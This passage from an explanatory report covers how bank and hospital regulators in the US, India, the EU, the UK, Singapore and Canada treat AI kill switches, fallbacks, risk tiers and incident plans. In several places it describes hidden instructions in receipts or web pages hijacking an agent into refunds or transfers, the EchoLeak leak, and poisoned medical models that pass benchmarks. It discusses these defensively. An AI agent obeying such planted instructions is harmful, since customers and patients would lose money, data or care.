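The new version still covers development, validation, monitoring, governance and suppliers' models. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell describes it as more flexible than the old one, with a narrower definition of a model. A model is now a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to produce quantitative estimates, which excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules with no such theory behind them. The agencies also left out generative and agentic AI, which they call novel and rapidly evolving.

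This definition covers only part of the dispute agent. The fraud score is a model, but a fixed rule that refunds every claim below $25 is not. The guidance also excludes the language model that reads the merchant's PDF and the agent built around it. The bank could therefore validate the fraud score as thoroughly as the guidance suggests and still learn nothing about hidden instructions in receipts.

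The guidance is mild even for the fraud score. The agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and the OCC states that examiners will not criticise a bank for failing to follow it. The agencies also planned a request for information on banks' use of AI, including the kinds the guidance leaves out.

### The November framework for examiners

On 4 November the OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) gave examiners a framework for assessing banks' AI. The OCC considers it most applicable to generative and agentic systems, which the April guidance does not cover. The framework has sixteen components grouped under six pillars. The last column applies each pillar to the dispute agent.

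| Pillar | What the examiner considers | At the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Which actions the system may take | May the agent refuse a refund, or only pay one? |
| Risk | What happens if its output or action is wrong | How much could it pay out before anyone noticed? |
| Control | What prevents unauthorised or unsafe actions | Can a merchant's PDF make it close a case? |
| Oversight | Who monitors it and who answers for it | Which manager is responsible on a Sunday? |
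| Resilience | Whether the bank can detect, contain and repair a failure while essential work continues | How many disputes can clerks settle without it? |
| Assurance | What evidence shows that the controls still work | When did the kill switch last stop a test refund? |

According to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026), the framework creates no requirements for banks, and the OCC doesn't expect them to assess themselves against it. Examiners should adjust their work to the bank's size and to the importance of each use of AI. They shouldn't treat AI as a separate category of risk, because it mostly changes risks that banks already manage, such as operational, compliance and credit risk.

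According to *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, a bank may document and test incident plans under the framework for more consequential or autonomous systems. These plans set out how the bank would detect and contain a failure, suspend the system, continue the service, recover, escalate the problem and remedy any harm. They may cover the fallback as well as the AI system. Before deployment, the bank may also write down the circumstances that call for suspension, so that staff don't have to argue about them during an incident.

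The cybersecurity components include identity and access, data and model integrity, secure development, monitoring, incident response and recovery. A bank may treat an agent's permissions and tools as part of its attack surface, meaning everything an attacker could try to exploit. A dispute agent that can write freely to merchants would then have a larger attack surface than one that fills in a fixed form, even if both run on the same model.

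The OCC's description of a human on the loop requires active monitoring, the authority to intervene and a practical ability to do so. An analyst who watches the agent's refunds on a screen but has to find an engineer to stop them meets only the first of these requirements.

Banks have good reason to prepare for questions about AI. Tolomia (2026), citing Reuters, says AI is a standing topic in every routine examination by the OCC and the Federal Reserve, although the agencies had not required specific practices and were mostly gathering facts. By October, US regulators were also asking banks whether they could control increasingly autonomous systems, according to unnamed sources in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026). In PYMNTS's *What Banks Can Do to Prepare for OCC Scrutiny of AI* (2026), the lawyer Alexander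 Boyd advises banks to start by documenting what each AI tool is allowed to do, what customer data it can reach and who can shut it down.

### Ranking systems by what they can do

The framework includes an illustrative method for sorting AI systems into risk tiers. The OCC suggests classifying a system by its potential consequences, how much authority the bank has given it and how closely people oversee it, not by its technical sophistication. For example, a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff with internal drafts.

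Suppose the bank also has such a drafting assistant, which helps staff write policies and memos. The assistant runs on the newest and most capable model the bank can rent, while the dispute agent uses an older one. The table compares the two systems on some of the factors that Morrison Foerster lists.

| Factor | Dispute agent | Drafting assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Consequence of a mistake | A customer loses her refund, or a fraudster receives one | A memo contains an error |
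| Reversibility | Money sent to a fraudster may be gone | A colleague corrects the memo |
| Autonomy | Pays most refunds by itself | A person decides whether to use the text |
| Permissions | Reads transactions, starts refunds, writes to merchants | Reads files that the user selects |
| Data | Customers' payments | Internal policies |
| Technical sophistication | Lower | Higher |

The dispute agent belongs in the higher tier on every row except the last. If a fault made it approve all of a day's 2,000 disputes, at an average of $240 each, it would pay out $480,000, including refunds that customers were due. The same fault in the drafting assistant might produce 2,000 bad paragraphs, but none would have any effect until a person acted on it.

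A bank can lower a system's risk without changing its model. Removing the agent's refund tool would reduce the amount it could pay, while replacing its language model with fixed rules would not. New permissions can also raise the risk when the model stays the same, so the bank needs a new assessment if it lets the drafting assistant email its text directly to customers.

"Internal drafting" can also be risky. Microsoft 365 Copilot, the target of the EchoLeak attack, could put employees' data at risk just by answering their questions. If the bank's assistant could search every employee's mailbox and load images from the web, its access to data would matter almost as much as the agent's ability to make payments. This is why the list of factors includes data sensitivity and the scope of permissions. A bank that looked only at who can start a transaction would miss the risk of a data leak.

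How the bank combines the factors also affects the result. Suppose it scores the dispute agent 5 out of 5 for consequences and 1 for complexity. The average is 3, which would put an agent that moves customers' money in the middle tier. In its June draft, *Guidance on Regulatory Principles for Model Risk Management, 2026* (2026), the Reserve Bank of India warns that low complexity should not lower the tier of a highly important model too far. Using the highest score instead of the average would avoid this problem but would put more systems in the top tier.

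Assigning an agent to a lower tier because a human oversees it carries a similar danger. A bank could add a reviewer who approves everything, record the agent as supervised and reduce its other controls. Examiners would need evidence that the reviewer sometimes rejects what the agent proposes.

### Kill switches in India

The Reserve Bank of India is more direct about shutdown than US agencies. Under its June draft, banks and other lenders should have ways to override, suspend or deactivate AI models, including kill switches. Their continuity plans should cover models that fail, degrade or become unavailable, with fallbacks such as manual work or a backup. These are still proposals, mostly worded as what a bank "should" do, and they may change after public consultation.

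The draft also covers more systems, because its definition of a model includes AI and rules that materially affect decisions, whether or not the bank calls them models. A spreadsheet that sets loan rates counts as a model. In India, the same guidance would therefore cover the dispute agent, its fraud score and its $25 rule.

A bank should use only models that are in its inventory. The inventory also lists models under development and retired models, which generally stay on it for at least ten years. Tracking retired models matters because old code can still cause harm, as Knight Capital's losses came from a function that it had stopped using nine years earlier but never removed.

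The Reserve Bank asks for tests with abnormal and hostile inputs, and for red-teaming, in which testers attack the system as an adversary would. Models that customers use should have controls against prompt injection, and customers should be able to ask for a person. Firms should also watch for reviewers coming to rely on the model or tiring of making decisions.

The part on suppliers will be the hardest to comply with. A bank should validate a supplier's model independently, whatever certificates the supplier provides. But a bank that rents a language model can only test how the model behaves in the bank's own service, and retest it when the provider updates it. The Reserve Bank partly anticipates this. If the supplier discloses too little, the bank using the model should identify the resulting risks and reduce them, for instance by limiting what it uses the model for. For the dispute agent,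 that could mean letting the model read receipts but leaving refusals to clerks.

Validation could also slow down emergency repairs. Under the draft, a model must go through validation and approval again after a material change, and a board committee approves high-risk models. The bank defines what counts as material, so it should decide beforehand that removing a tool or suspending the agent is not a material change. Otherwise, a dangerous agent could keep running until the committee meets.

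### Binding rules in Europe, the UK and Singapore

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which is binding law, has applied to banks and most other financial firms since January 2025. It regulates information technology in general and has no separate chapter on AI, so AI agents fall under the same rules as other IT systems.

DORA requires a bank to keep inventories of its technology and of the business functions that depend on it. The bank must test systems that support critical or important functions at least once a year, and authorities can require selected firms to undergo a simulated attack, normally every three years. It must also keep a register of its technology contracts and have exit plans for suppliers that support critical or important functions. It must have plans for containing each type of incident and be able to cut or divide its networks at once to stop a problem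 from spreading.

Cutting a network connection doesn't necessarily stop an agent. If the dispute agent and the payment system run in the same part of the bank's cloud account, there may be no connection between them that the bank can cut without stopping other payments. A separate switch for each tool would meet DORA's purpose better, although the law doesn't specifically require one.

The EU's AI Act says the people overseeing a high-risk AI system should be able to stop it safely. High-risk systems include those that assess people's creditworthiness, so a loan-scoring model would probably count, but the dispute agent probably would not, even though it can send money by itself. The Act's duties take effect in stages.

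The UK has binding rules that focus on a bank's services rather than its technology. Banks must identify their important business services and set an impact tolerance for each, meaning the most disruption they can accept. Since March 2025, banks have had to be able to stay within these limits in severe but plausible scenarios.

The bank could apply such a limit to disputes to work out how long it could do without its agent. Suppose it decides that no customer should wait more than five days for a decision. If clerks settle 800 disputes a day and the backlog grows by 1,200 a day, a customer who files a dispute t days after the shutdown joins a queue of 1,200t cases, which takes the clerks 1,200t/800, or 1.5t, days to clear. Anyone who files more than about three days and eight hours after the shutdown would therefore wait more than five days. By then the bank needs a repaired agent, more clerks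 or a simpler way to settle small claims.

In the UK, the Prudential Regulation Authority supervises the safety of banks. Since May 2024, it has expected banks that are approved to calculate capital requirements with their own models to keep an inventory of their models, rank them by risk and validate them independently. These expectations cover AI models. The Financial Conduct Authority said in 2025 that it did not plan AI-specific rules. The Treasury can designate suppliers that the financial system depends on, and regulators then oversee those suppliers directly.

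Singapore has a stricter limit on downtime. A binding notice from its central bank, the Monetary Authority of Singapore, requires banks to be able to restore each critical system within four hours and allows at most four hours of unplanned downtime in any 12 months. A bank that halted its payment-screening model three times in a year, for 90 minutes each time, would break the limit if payments also stopped, because the downtime would total 4.5 hours. If a simpler set of rules took over screening immediately, the halts might not count as downtime.

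In November 2025 the authority also proposed guidelines on AI risk. Under the proposal, financial firms would keep an inventory of their AI, assess how important each use is, and apply controls from development to retirement, including testing and checks on suppliers.

Rules about downtime conflict with rules about kill switches. A bank that fears breaching a four-hour downtime limit may hesitate to stop a system that is behaving badly, while one that has a kill switch but no fallback may stop it promptly and leave customers without service. A fallback that staff have tested resolves most of the conflict, so regulators who ask about the kill switch should ask about the fallback at the same time. European supervisors seem to be moving in this direction. Anand and colleagues report that the Bank of England and the European Central Bank are pressing banks to improve their recovery plans.

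### Canada's advice to move faster

In April 2026, Canada's banking supervisor, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), published a bulletin called *Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. It mostly concerns attackers who use AI to find and exploit weaknesses faster than banks can repair them. It lists measures that institutions "can consider" and ties them to three existing guidelines on technology, resilience and suppliers.

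The bulletin suggests limiting what AI may do by itself, keeping an up-to-date inventory of the technology behind critical operations, having testers use AI in their attacks, and monitoring more closely whether suppliers can keep working under pressure. It also suggests dividing systems so that a failure in one does not spread to the others, but it does not mention kill switches.

OSFI also encourages banks to automate. Banks that don't use AI in their defence may fall behind attackers who do, so OSFI recommends considering AI for sorting alerts and for parts of the response, with people overseeing high-impact decisions. But it warns that frequent patches can cause outages. A bank that followed both pieces of advice would install updates more quickly but in stages. CrowdStrike's customers could not stage the data file that crashed their computers.

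A separate Canadian guideline on models takes effect in May 2027. It covers AI and asks institutions to keep an inventory of their models.

The next table sets out these positions together.

| | Status | Inventory | Testing | Suppliers | Shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: OCC framework | Guidance for examiners; no requirements for banks | May link each system to its owner, limits and fallback | According to importance | One of the sixteen components | May document and test suspension and recovery |
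| India: June 2026 draft | Proposal | Every model, including retired ones | Hostile inputs and red-teaming | Independent validation, audit rights, exit plans | Kill switches and fallbacks |
| Canada: April 2026 bulletin | Advice linked to existing guidelines | Technology behind critical operations | Simulated attacks that use AI | Monitoring of resilience | Limits on autonomy; containment; no kill switch |
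| EU: DORA | Binding law | Technology and the functions that depend on it | Yearly for critical or important functions | Register of contracts, exit plans | Containment plans; networks that can be cut at once |
| UK | Binding resilience rules; guidance on models | Models, for banks within the guidance | Severe but plausible scenarios | Direct oversight of designated suppliers | Service must stay within its impact tolerance |
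| Singapore | Binding notice on technology; 2025 proposal on AI | All AI uses, under the proposal | Before and during use, under the proposal | Checks on suppliers' AI, under the proposal | Critical systems restored within four hours, under the notice |

Under the Bank Service Company Act and the Home Owners' Loan Act, the OCC in the US can also examine certain services that outside companies provide to banks, a power not listed in the table. This could well cover a company that hosts a bank's dispute agent, but it is less clear that it would cover the developer of a general-purpose model that thousands of other businesses also rent.

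### How ready banks are to stop a system

The most quoted figure on this comes from Wolters Kluwer's *US Banking AI Risk and Governance Index*, a survey of 230 US banking professionals at institutions with assets from under $1 billion to more than $50 billion. Of the respondents, 30% were directors or senior directors and 31% were vice-presidents or top executives.

In a release dated 28 May, Wolters Kluwer (2026) reported that 37.83% of the panel (87 people) considered their institution least prepared for regulatory reporting of an AI failure, and 34.35% (79 people) for using a model kill switch. Together, these two groups made up 72% of the panel.

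American Banker's *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting* explains that the survey asked people to choose the area in which their bank was least prepared, but its headline presents the answers as a count of banks that lack something. Someone might choose kill switches even though their bank had a tested one, because everything else was in better order, or choose reporting at a bank with no kill switch because reporting was worse. The share of banks without a kill switch could therefore be higher or lower than 34%.

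There are other reasons to be cautious about the survey. The respondents are individuals rather than banks, and several may work for the same bank. Wolters Kluwer also sells compliance products. Even with a random sample of 230, a result of 34% would have a margin of error of about six percentage points either way.

The result is still useful because nearly three-quarters of a senior panel, given a choice of weaknesses, picked one of two tasks that a bank has to perform during an incident. A supervisor could get a better measure by asking each bank when it last ran a shutdown drill, how long the agent took to stop, and how many cases the fallback handled that day.

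The survey also covered human weaknesses. Automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily, ranked first at 34.21%, ahead of badly aligned incentives at 27.19%. This finding is relevant to any rule that counts a human reviewer as a safeguard.

### Agents that customers bring

The examples so far involve AI systems that the bank chose, but customers can also use their own agents. Suppose a customer gives a personal-finance agent her bank login and asks it to find charges she doesn't recognise. The agent signs in as her, reads a year of payments and quickly files nine disputes.

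The bank has not vetted this agent and may not know that it exists, because the bank's logs show only the customer's login. The agent is not in the bank's inventory, and the bank's kill switch cannot stop it. If the bank blocks the login, it also locks out the customer. If the bank does nothing and someone has hijacked the agent with a hidden instruction on a shopping site, the agent's next request may be a transfer instead of a dispute.

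Morrison Foerster notes that, under the OCC's framework, a bank's resilience arrangements may cover outside agents that interact through the bank's channels, as well as the bank's own systems and fallbacks. The framework lets the bank decide how to do this.

A separate credential for the customer's agent would solve much of the problem. The customer could let the agent read payments and file disputes but not send money, and the bank could revoke the agent's access without affecting the customer's own. This works only if customers use it, and an agent that signs in with the customer's password will often be easier to set up. The bank may therefore also need to limit what any newly connected device can do in its first few days, and to ask the customer to confirm large payments on a device the agent can't control.

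It is also unclear who should bear the loss. US rules on electronic payments generally treat a transfer as authorised if the customer gave her card or login to the person who made it, until she tells the bank that this person may no longer act for her. These rules were written for people, and they do not clearly cover an AI agent to which a customer has given her login but which follows a criminal's hidden instruction instead of hers.

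Outside agents can also pass prompt injections to the bank's own agents. A customer's dispute may now be written by a program that has read hundreds of web pages, any of which could have contained an injection. The bank should therefore treat a customer's message with as much suspicion as a merchant's PDF, even when the customer is honest.

### Whether banks need AI-specific duties

Supervisors disagree with some state officials and commentators about whether existing rules are enough. In *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, Patrick Harker (2026), a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, acknowledges that recent federal guidance stopped short of rules. But he argues that examiners have much of what they need and can use existing tools to make sure AI systems operate safely. The OCC's refusal to treat AI as a separate category of risk is consistent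 with his view.

The best argument for this view is the OCC's example of the rules-based agent and the drafting model. A duty that applied only to AI might cover the drafting model and miss the agent. Banks would then pay lawyers to establish what counts as AI, or replace a language model with a worse system to avoid the duty. Customers who lose a refund suffer the same harm whether a language model, a fixed rule or a clerk caused it, and laws on payments and fair lending already apply to all three.

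State attorneys general have resisted leaving AI oversight to federal agencies. In May 2025, 40 of them wrote to Congress to oppose a proposed ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. Their letter was about AI in general, so it doesn't show that all 40 want special rules for banks.

A Massachusetts case shows how the two positions can overlap. In July 2025 the state's attorney general reached a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest Operations, a student lender, over allegations that its AI lending model disadvantaged Black, Hispanic and non-citizen applicants. Earnest denied wrongdoing. The attorney general relied on existing consumer-protection and lending laws, which supports Harker's side. But the settlement came only after the alleged harm, and it required Earnest to set up governance and testing for its AI models, which are the kind of specific duties the other side wants.

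The strongest argument for new duties is that a faulty kill switch may go uncorrected until a bank needs it. A bank can run an agent for two years without a working switch, and an examiner would see only good results. Neither the April guidance nor the November framework requires the bank to have one. Law360's *OCC, FDIC Raise Bar For Examiners To Criticize Banks* also reports that two of the agencies are directing examiners towards material financial risks and away from concerns about process and documentation, so an examiner may well treat an untested switch as a gap in the paperwork.

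Existing rules may also leave nobody accountable for a process that spans several teams. At the dispute agent's bank, one team validates the fraud score, another manages the supplier of the language model and a third runs the payment system. Each could do its own job well while nobody is accountable for the whole process that refuses a customer's refund. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* proposes testing whether the bank can name the person accountable for each AI agent in a critical process without making a phone call first. Corporate Compliance Insights adds that, before an incident begins, this person needs the power to shut the agent down, because a model can repeat one mistake across thousands of decisions before anyone sees the pattern. Banks can adopt both proposals without a new law, but without one they are also free to ignore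 them.

Knight Capital's case suggests a way between the two sides. The US Securities and Exchange Commission fined the firm $12 million under a rule that requires brokers with market access to have controls that stop orders above preset limits. The rule does not mention AI, but it is binding and specific, and it depends on what a system can do rather than how it works. It did not prevent Knight's loss, because Knight's limit was not connected to anything, but it gave the regulator a clear duty to enforce.

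A similar rule for banks could cover any software that sends customers' money or refuses their claims without human approval. It could require a named person who can stop the software at any hour, a fallback whose capacity is known, and a yearly drill of both. The rule would cover the dispute agent and the OCC's simple rules-based agent, but not the drafting assistant. Small banks would struggle most to comply, since a bank with 40 employees can't easily keep someone on call every night. Such a bank could instead let its agent pay refunds only during office hours.

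## Securing clinical AI without endangering patients

Before a hospital suspends a clinical AI system, it has to compare the harm the system may be doing with the harm of losing it. A bank that wrongly stops its dispute agent can usually pay its customers a few days late, but a hospital can't always make up for a shutdown afterwards, because a patient who gets worse unnoticed may die within a day.

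### What patients lose when the AI stops

Two more hypothetical systems show how much this varies. A deterioration alert reads the vital signs and laboratory results of 400 inpatients every 15 minutes and pages a nurse when it predicts a patient will get worse. An AI-enabled X-ray machine checks images for collapsed lungs and moves suspicious ones to the top of the radiologist's list.

| | Scribe | Deterioration alert | X-ray machine |
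|---|---|---|---|
| A wrong output | Puts a wrong dose in the record if the doctor misses it | Delays care for a sick patient, or sends nurses to a healthy one | Leaves an urgent image behind routine ones |
| Sudden loss | Makes clinics run late | May go unnoticed, because no page looks like good news | Leaves images unsorted or, if the whole machine stops, prevents X-rays |
| Fallback | Doctors type their own notes | Nurses score vital signs by hand | Radiologists sort images by the ward's stated urgency; another machine takes the X-rays |
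| Who could order suspension | Any doctor for one clinic; the director of outpatient services for all | The senior doctor on duty, with the security team | The duty radiologist for the AI; clinical engineers for the machine |

Losing the scribe mostly takes up doctors' time. If the hospital has shortened appointments to 12 minutes because of the scribe, a doctor sees 20 patients in a four-hour clinic. Without it, typing notes might add four minutes per patient, so either the clinic would run 80 minutes late or the doctor would see only 15 patients.

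Losing the deterioration alert is more dangerous because nurses may not notice that it has stopped. The hospital can show each ward the time of the last score, and a separate program can raise an alarm if no new scores arrive for half an hour.

The danger to patients depends on how much of the X-ray machine the hospital turns off. If a radiologist reads 12 images an hour and 24 are waiting, a new image waits two hours without the AI unless someone marks it as urgent. A collapsed lung can become life-threatening well within that time. If the security team disconnects the entire machine, there may be no image to read. The team therefore needs to be able to switch off the AI function separately.

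### Adding the fallback before removing the AI

The Health Sector Coordinating Council, a coalition of US health care organisations and companies that advises the government, published its *Health Industry AI Cyber Governance Framework Implementation Guide* in 2026. A playbook template in the guide gives the example of a sepsis model whose sensitivity, the share of real cases it catches, drops from 0.85 to 0.60. Switching off the model may not help patients much.

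Suppose 20 patients deteriorate in a week, and the model catches 17 of them when it works properly but 12 when it is faulty. If nurses scoring vital signs by hand replace the faulty model and catch 65%, or 13, they catch only one more patient than it did. Using both methods would catch 86% (1 − 0.40 × 0.35), or about 17, if they miss patients independently. In practice they would probably miss some of the same patients, but using both should still catch more than either alone.

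Keeping the faulty model running makes sense when its main fault is failing to flag some patients, but less sense when it sends nurses many false pages, because each one takes a nurse away from another patient. If an intruder is using the alert's account to read other records, the hospital could first restrict the account to vital signs and laboratory results and block its outbound connections. The pages could then continue while the investigation starts.

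### Who decides, and in what order

The Council's governance guide makes security and IT operations staff responsible for activating the kill switch or the fallback. It holds the chief information security officer accountable for security and the chief medical officer accountable for clinical safety. The two officers may disagree during an intrusion if activating the kill switch would leave 400 patients without their alert.

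The Council's rule for such conflicts, written for committee decisions, puts patient safety first. It also disqualifies any system with an unmitigated security risk that could compromise patient safety, whatever the clinical benefit. Both sides can appeal to patient safety, so the rule won't settle the argument during the night. The hospital should decide in advance who can suspend each system. For instance, the analyst could suspend the scribe without consent but need the senior doctor's consent to suspend the alert. If the doctor doesn't answer within ten minutes, the analyst could tell the wards to start hand scoring and then suspend the alert.

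The Health Sector Coordinating Council's *Third-Party AI Risk and Supply Chain Transparency Guide* (2026) recommends four levels of response: limiting the request rate, restricting inputs or outputs, reducing what the system can do, and shutting it down. The hospital should plan how to continue care at each level. This order suits the scribe, but a rate limit on the deterioration alert could hold back the page about the sickest patient. Stopping the alert from writing to patients' records while it continues to page nurses may be safer. Each hospital should therefore rank the levels by their effect on patients, which may differ from their technical severity.

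The governance guide also calls for removing a compromised AI system from the clinical workflow without letting containment affect that workflow, which hospitals can't literally do. The third-party guide more practically calls for suspending the system if the risk of harm outweighs the benefit of keeping it running.

The Council wants hospitals to be able to interrupt an AI agent partway through a series of actions, hold the remaining actions for review and preserve the agent's state. But if an agent is changing a patient's medicine, stopping it after it cancels the old prescription and before it orders the new one would leave the patient with neither. The kill switch should treat such pairs of steps as one action, or immediately pass the unfinished step to a pharmacist.

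### Why downtime procedures decay

A downtime procedure describes how staff carry on when a computer system is unavailable. For the deterioration alert, it would include a paper scoring chart, the score at which a nurse calls a doctor, and the phone number to call. It would also specify who enters the paper readings afterwards. Without those readings, the alert restarts with a gap of several hours in its data and may be inaccurate for the patients whose condition changed most during the outage.

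The Council's governance guide calls for every AI system in a clinical workflow to have a written fallback that is tested at least once a year, with trained staff and enough capacity to work manually until the system is back. Hospitals should estimate the effect of losing each system for an hour, a day, three days and a week. Scoring 400 patients by hand six times a day, at two minutes per score, takes 80 hours of nursing time a day. A ward could manage this for an evening but would need extra staff for a week.

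Staff who rely on AI for a long time can lose their manual skills. The Council calls this a particularly insidious form of dependence because it weakens the fallback while the AI works well. Staff turnover adds to the problem. If a ward has 40 nurses and eight are on duty during its annual drill, the average nurse practises once in five years, and some leave before their turn. The fallback procedure also becomes outdated when the hospital changes its phone numbers, forms or staffing.

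The Council accepts either a discussion exercise or a live drill as the yearly test, but only a drill shows whether a nurse can still score a patient correctly. Each ward could score patients by hand for one shift a month while the alert runs as usual. This would keep nurses in practice and show the hospital how often the two methods disagree. Josephson (2026), in *The next cybersecurity test is whether care can continue*, similarly recommends testing fallbacks with the people who deliver care.

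A practised fallback also lets the hospital stop a suspicious system sooner. In the earlier example of a deterioration model, halting at once was better if the alert was more than 25% likely to be real. If drills reduce the expected number of deteriorations missed because of a needless halt from 0.02 to 0.005, that threshold drops to about 8%.

The fallback must also work when several systems fail at once, as happened in the CrowdStrike outage and could happen when several products depend on the same language model. The Council recommends recording which model underlies each product and rehearsing the failure of several systems. Systems can also fail without an attack, for example if a model provider retires a model that the scribe's vendor rents. The Council suggests asking vendors for at least 12 to 18 months' notice before they discontinue a product.

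### What HIPAA requires

The Security Rule under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) is binding US law and protects the confidentiality, integrity and availability of electronic health information that identifies patients. It applies to most hospitals and doctors, to health insurers, and to vendors that handle such data for them, so it covers the data in all three systems. The FDA, which regulates medical devices, oversees fewer of these systems.

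| | HIPAA Security Rule | FDA device rules |
|---|---|---|
| Scribe | Hospital and vendor | Generally none |
| Deterioration alert | Hospital, and the vendor if it handles patient data | Depends on the alert's purpose and whether clinicians can check the basis for its advice |
| X-ray machine | Hospital, and the manufacturer if it handles patient data for the hospital | Manufacturer |

Under the Security Rule, a hospital must analyse its risks, control and record access, respond to security incidents, and have an emergency plan that covers backups, recovery and access to patient data during an outage. The rule does not mention kill switches, and it protects data rather than medical accuracy. The hospital may therefore still comply with the rule if the deterioration alert becomes less accurate because the hospital's patients have changed.

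Testing the emergency plan is "addressable" under the HIPAA Security Rule, which means a hospital must do it if it is reasonable and appropriate. Otherwise, the hospital must document why not and adopt an equivalent measure where that is reasonable. In January 2025 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) proposed a version that would remove most of this flexibility. Hospitals would have to test their emergency plans every year, keep an inventory of their technology and a map of their networks, and have procedures for restoring important systems within 72 hours. HHS estimated the cost at about $9 billion in the first year, and hospital groups asked it to withdraw the proposal. The existing rule applies until a final one replaces it.

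Even the proposed 72-hour recovery target would be a poor one for clinical AI. Losing the scribe for three days would be a nuisance, but staff would need a replacement for the deterioration alert within minutes.

### Patches, retraining and rollbacks

Section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act sets cybersecurity requirements for devices that contain software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack. The manufacturer must have a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities, provide patches, and give the FDA a list of the device's software components. These duties apply to devices submitted for authorisation since March 2023, so an older X-ray machine may have none of these protections. They also fall on the manufacturer, not the hospital. (The Council's governance guide at one point cites Section 524B as if it were part of HIPAA, but describes it correctly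 later.)

Hospitals sometimes leave devices unpatched because they think the FDA must approve every change. Most moderate-risk devices need a new review only if a change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or greatly changes the intended use. Under the FDA's 2017 guidance on software changes, a patch that only strengthens security usually needs no new submission. The manufacturer tests the patch and records why it didn't need one. A patch that also changes which images the AI marks as urgent may need review.

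Retraining is more likely to need review, because new weights can change the results for any patient. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan that describes the changes it intends to make, how it will test them and what their risks are. Once the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, changes that follow the plan need no new submission.

For the X-ray machine, such a plan might allow retraining on images from additional hospitals if the new model still finds at least 90% of collapsed lungs and raises no more false alarms than the current one. It would not let the manufacturer add a fracture detector, because that is a different use. The test set also has to be large enough to show that the model meets the 90% minimum. If a retrained model finds 92 of 100 collapsed lungs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 85% to 96%.

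The Health Sector Coordinating Council advises hospitals to ask whether a device has an authorised plan and what the plan covers. Hospitals can also check the FDA's public list of more than 1,000 AI-enabled devices, though the list may be incomplete.

A rollback that only restores the device to its cleared specification usually needs no new submission either, but it may reopen the security hole that the update closed. In its third-party guide, the Council recommends a shortened revalidation of the restored model in the current environment. Hospitals should also check security settings after any update, because vendors' updates can reset them to their defaults.

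### How European rules compare

In the EU, most medical AI software needs an assessment by a notified body, a private organisation that a government has designated to assess devices. Under the Medical Device Regulation, the manufacturer must tell this body about substantial changes and may need its approval before releasing them. As adopted in 2017, the regulation had no direct counterpart to the FDA's change control plan.

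The EU's AI Act treats AI medical devices as high-risk if they need an assessment by a notified body, and a substantial modification to a high-risk system requires a new assessment. But for systems that continue to learn after release, changes do not count as substantial modifications if the provider defined them in advance and the first assessment covered them. The Act's duties for medical devices are among the last to take effect, and in late 2025 the European Commission proposed amendments to both the Act and the EU's medical device rules.

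| Change to the X-ray machine | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Patch that only improves security | Usually no new FDA review | Usually no new assessment |
| Retraining that could change results | New review, unless an authorised plan covers it | Notified body may need to approve it; the AI Act exempts some changes defined in advance |
| Return to an authorised version | Usually no new review | Usually no new assessment |
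| New use, such as finding fractures | New review | New assessment |

The AI Act also requires a hospital to suspend its use of a high-risk system, and to inform the provider and the authorities, if it has reason to think the system presents a risk to health or safety. The provision has no exception for cases in which suspension is more dangerous than continued use. A hospital can comply without much difficulty if it has a tested fallback, but without one it may have to break the law to protect its patients.

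### The Council's two guides

The third-party guide, published in April 2026, covers a purchased AI product from the decision to buy it to its removal. The governance guide, dated May and published on 1 June, covers the hospital's own organisation, including committees, access rights, updates and fallbacks. Both are voluntary. The governance guide often uses "must", but its requirements bind a hospital only if the hospital adopts them as policy.

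The guides recommend being more careful with updates than many hospitals probably are now. A hospital should first run a new version in a test environment, on data that reflect current patients, and compare the results with the old version's. For riskier systems, it could also run the new version alongside the old one for a while without affecting care. It should decide beforehand which results would make it return to the old version. Retraining deserves a stricter review than a routine patch, even when a vendor describes both as maintenance.

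The governance guide requires hospitals to find and fix the cause of an incident before they return a system to service. They must also test the system against its original benchmarks and on data from the period of the incident. The second test matters because poisoned medical models have passed standard benchmarks.

Clinicians must also review the care that patients received while the system was faulty. If it sorted 60 X-rays a day incorrectly for five days, a radiologist who reads 12 an hour would need 25 hours to read all 300. The hospital can shorten the wait for the patients at greatest risk by starting with images that nobody has read yet, then moving on to those of patients still in hospital.

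The third-party guide suggests that vendors report incidents within 2 to 24 hours, depending on severity, while the governance guide allows up to 72 hours for a compromised model. A patient could be admitted, deteriorate and die within 72 hours, so a hospital should ask the vendor of its deterioration alert to report within the shorter period.

The two guides also rank systems differently. The third-party guide grades safety and data sensitivity separately. Under it, an AI scribe would probably be medium-impact for safety if a doctor reviews every draft. The governance guide's policy template lists large-scale patient data among the criteria for its highest tier, so it could rank the same scribe above a prediction model that influences treatment. Separate grades are more useful in an incident because they show that the hospital can stop the scribe quickly to protect data without putting many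 patients at risk.

More than 480 organisations belong to the Council's cybersecurity group, and both hospitals and vendors helped write the guides. Their involvement makes the advice practical, but some contributors have a commercial interest. Ed Gaudet of Censinet, which sells risk-management software to health care organisations, co-led both guides. The guides contain expert recommendations but include no evidence that hospitals following them harm fewer patients.

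### Incident playbooks still to come

The Health Sector Coordinating Council announced practical playbooks for preparing for, detecting, responding to and recovering from AI incidents in *Health Sector Publishes Previews to AI Cybersecurity Guidances* (2025), and planned separate work on secure AI medical devices. TechTarget reported in June, in *New HSCC guidance confronts AI cyber risk, champions governance*, that more guidance would follow in the coming months, but a separate incident playbook does not appear to have been published yet.

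For now, hospitals can use the template in the governance guide. It covers six types of incident: model failure, deliberate manipulation, poisoned data, privacy breaches, unauthorised actions by agents, and compromised suppliers. For each one, the hospital has to write down how it would detect the problem, contain it, find the affected patients, save evidence and recover. The template leaves the details blank, including how large a drop in accuracy should count as an incident. The Council recommends at least one exercise a year, with every type of incident covered every two years.

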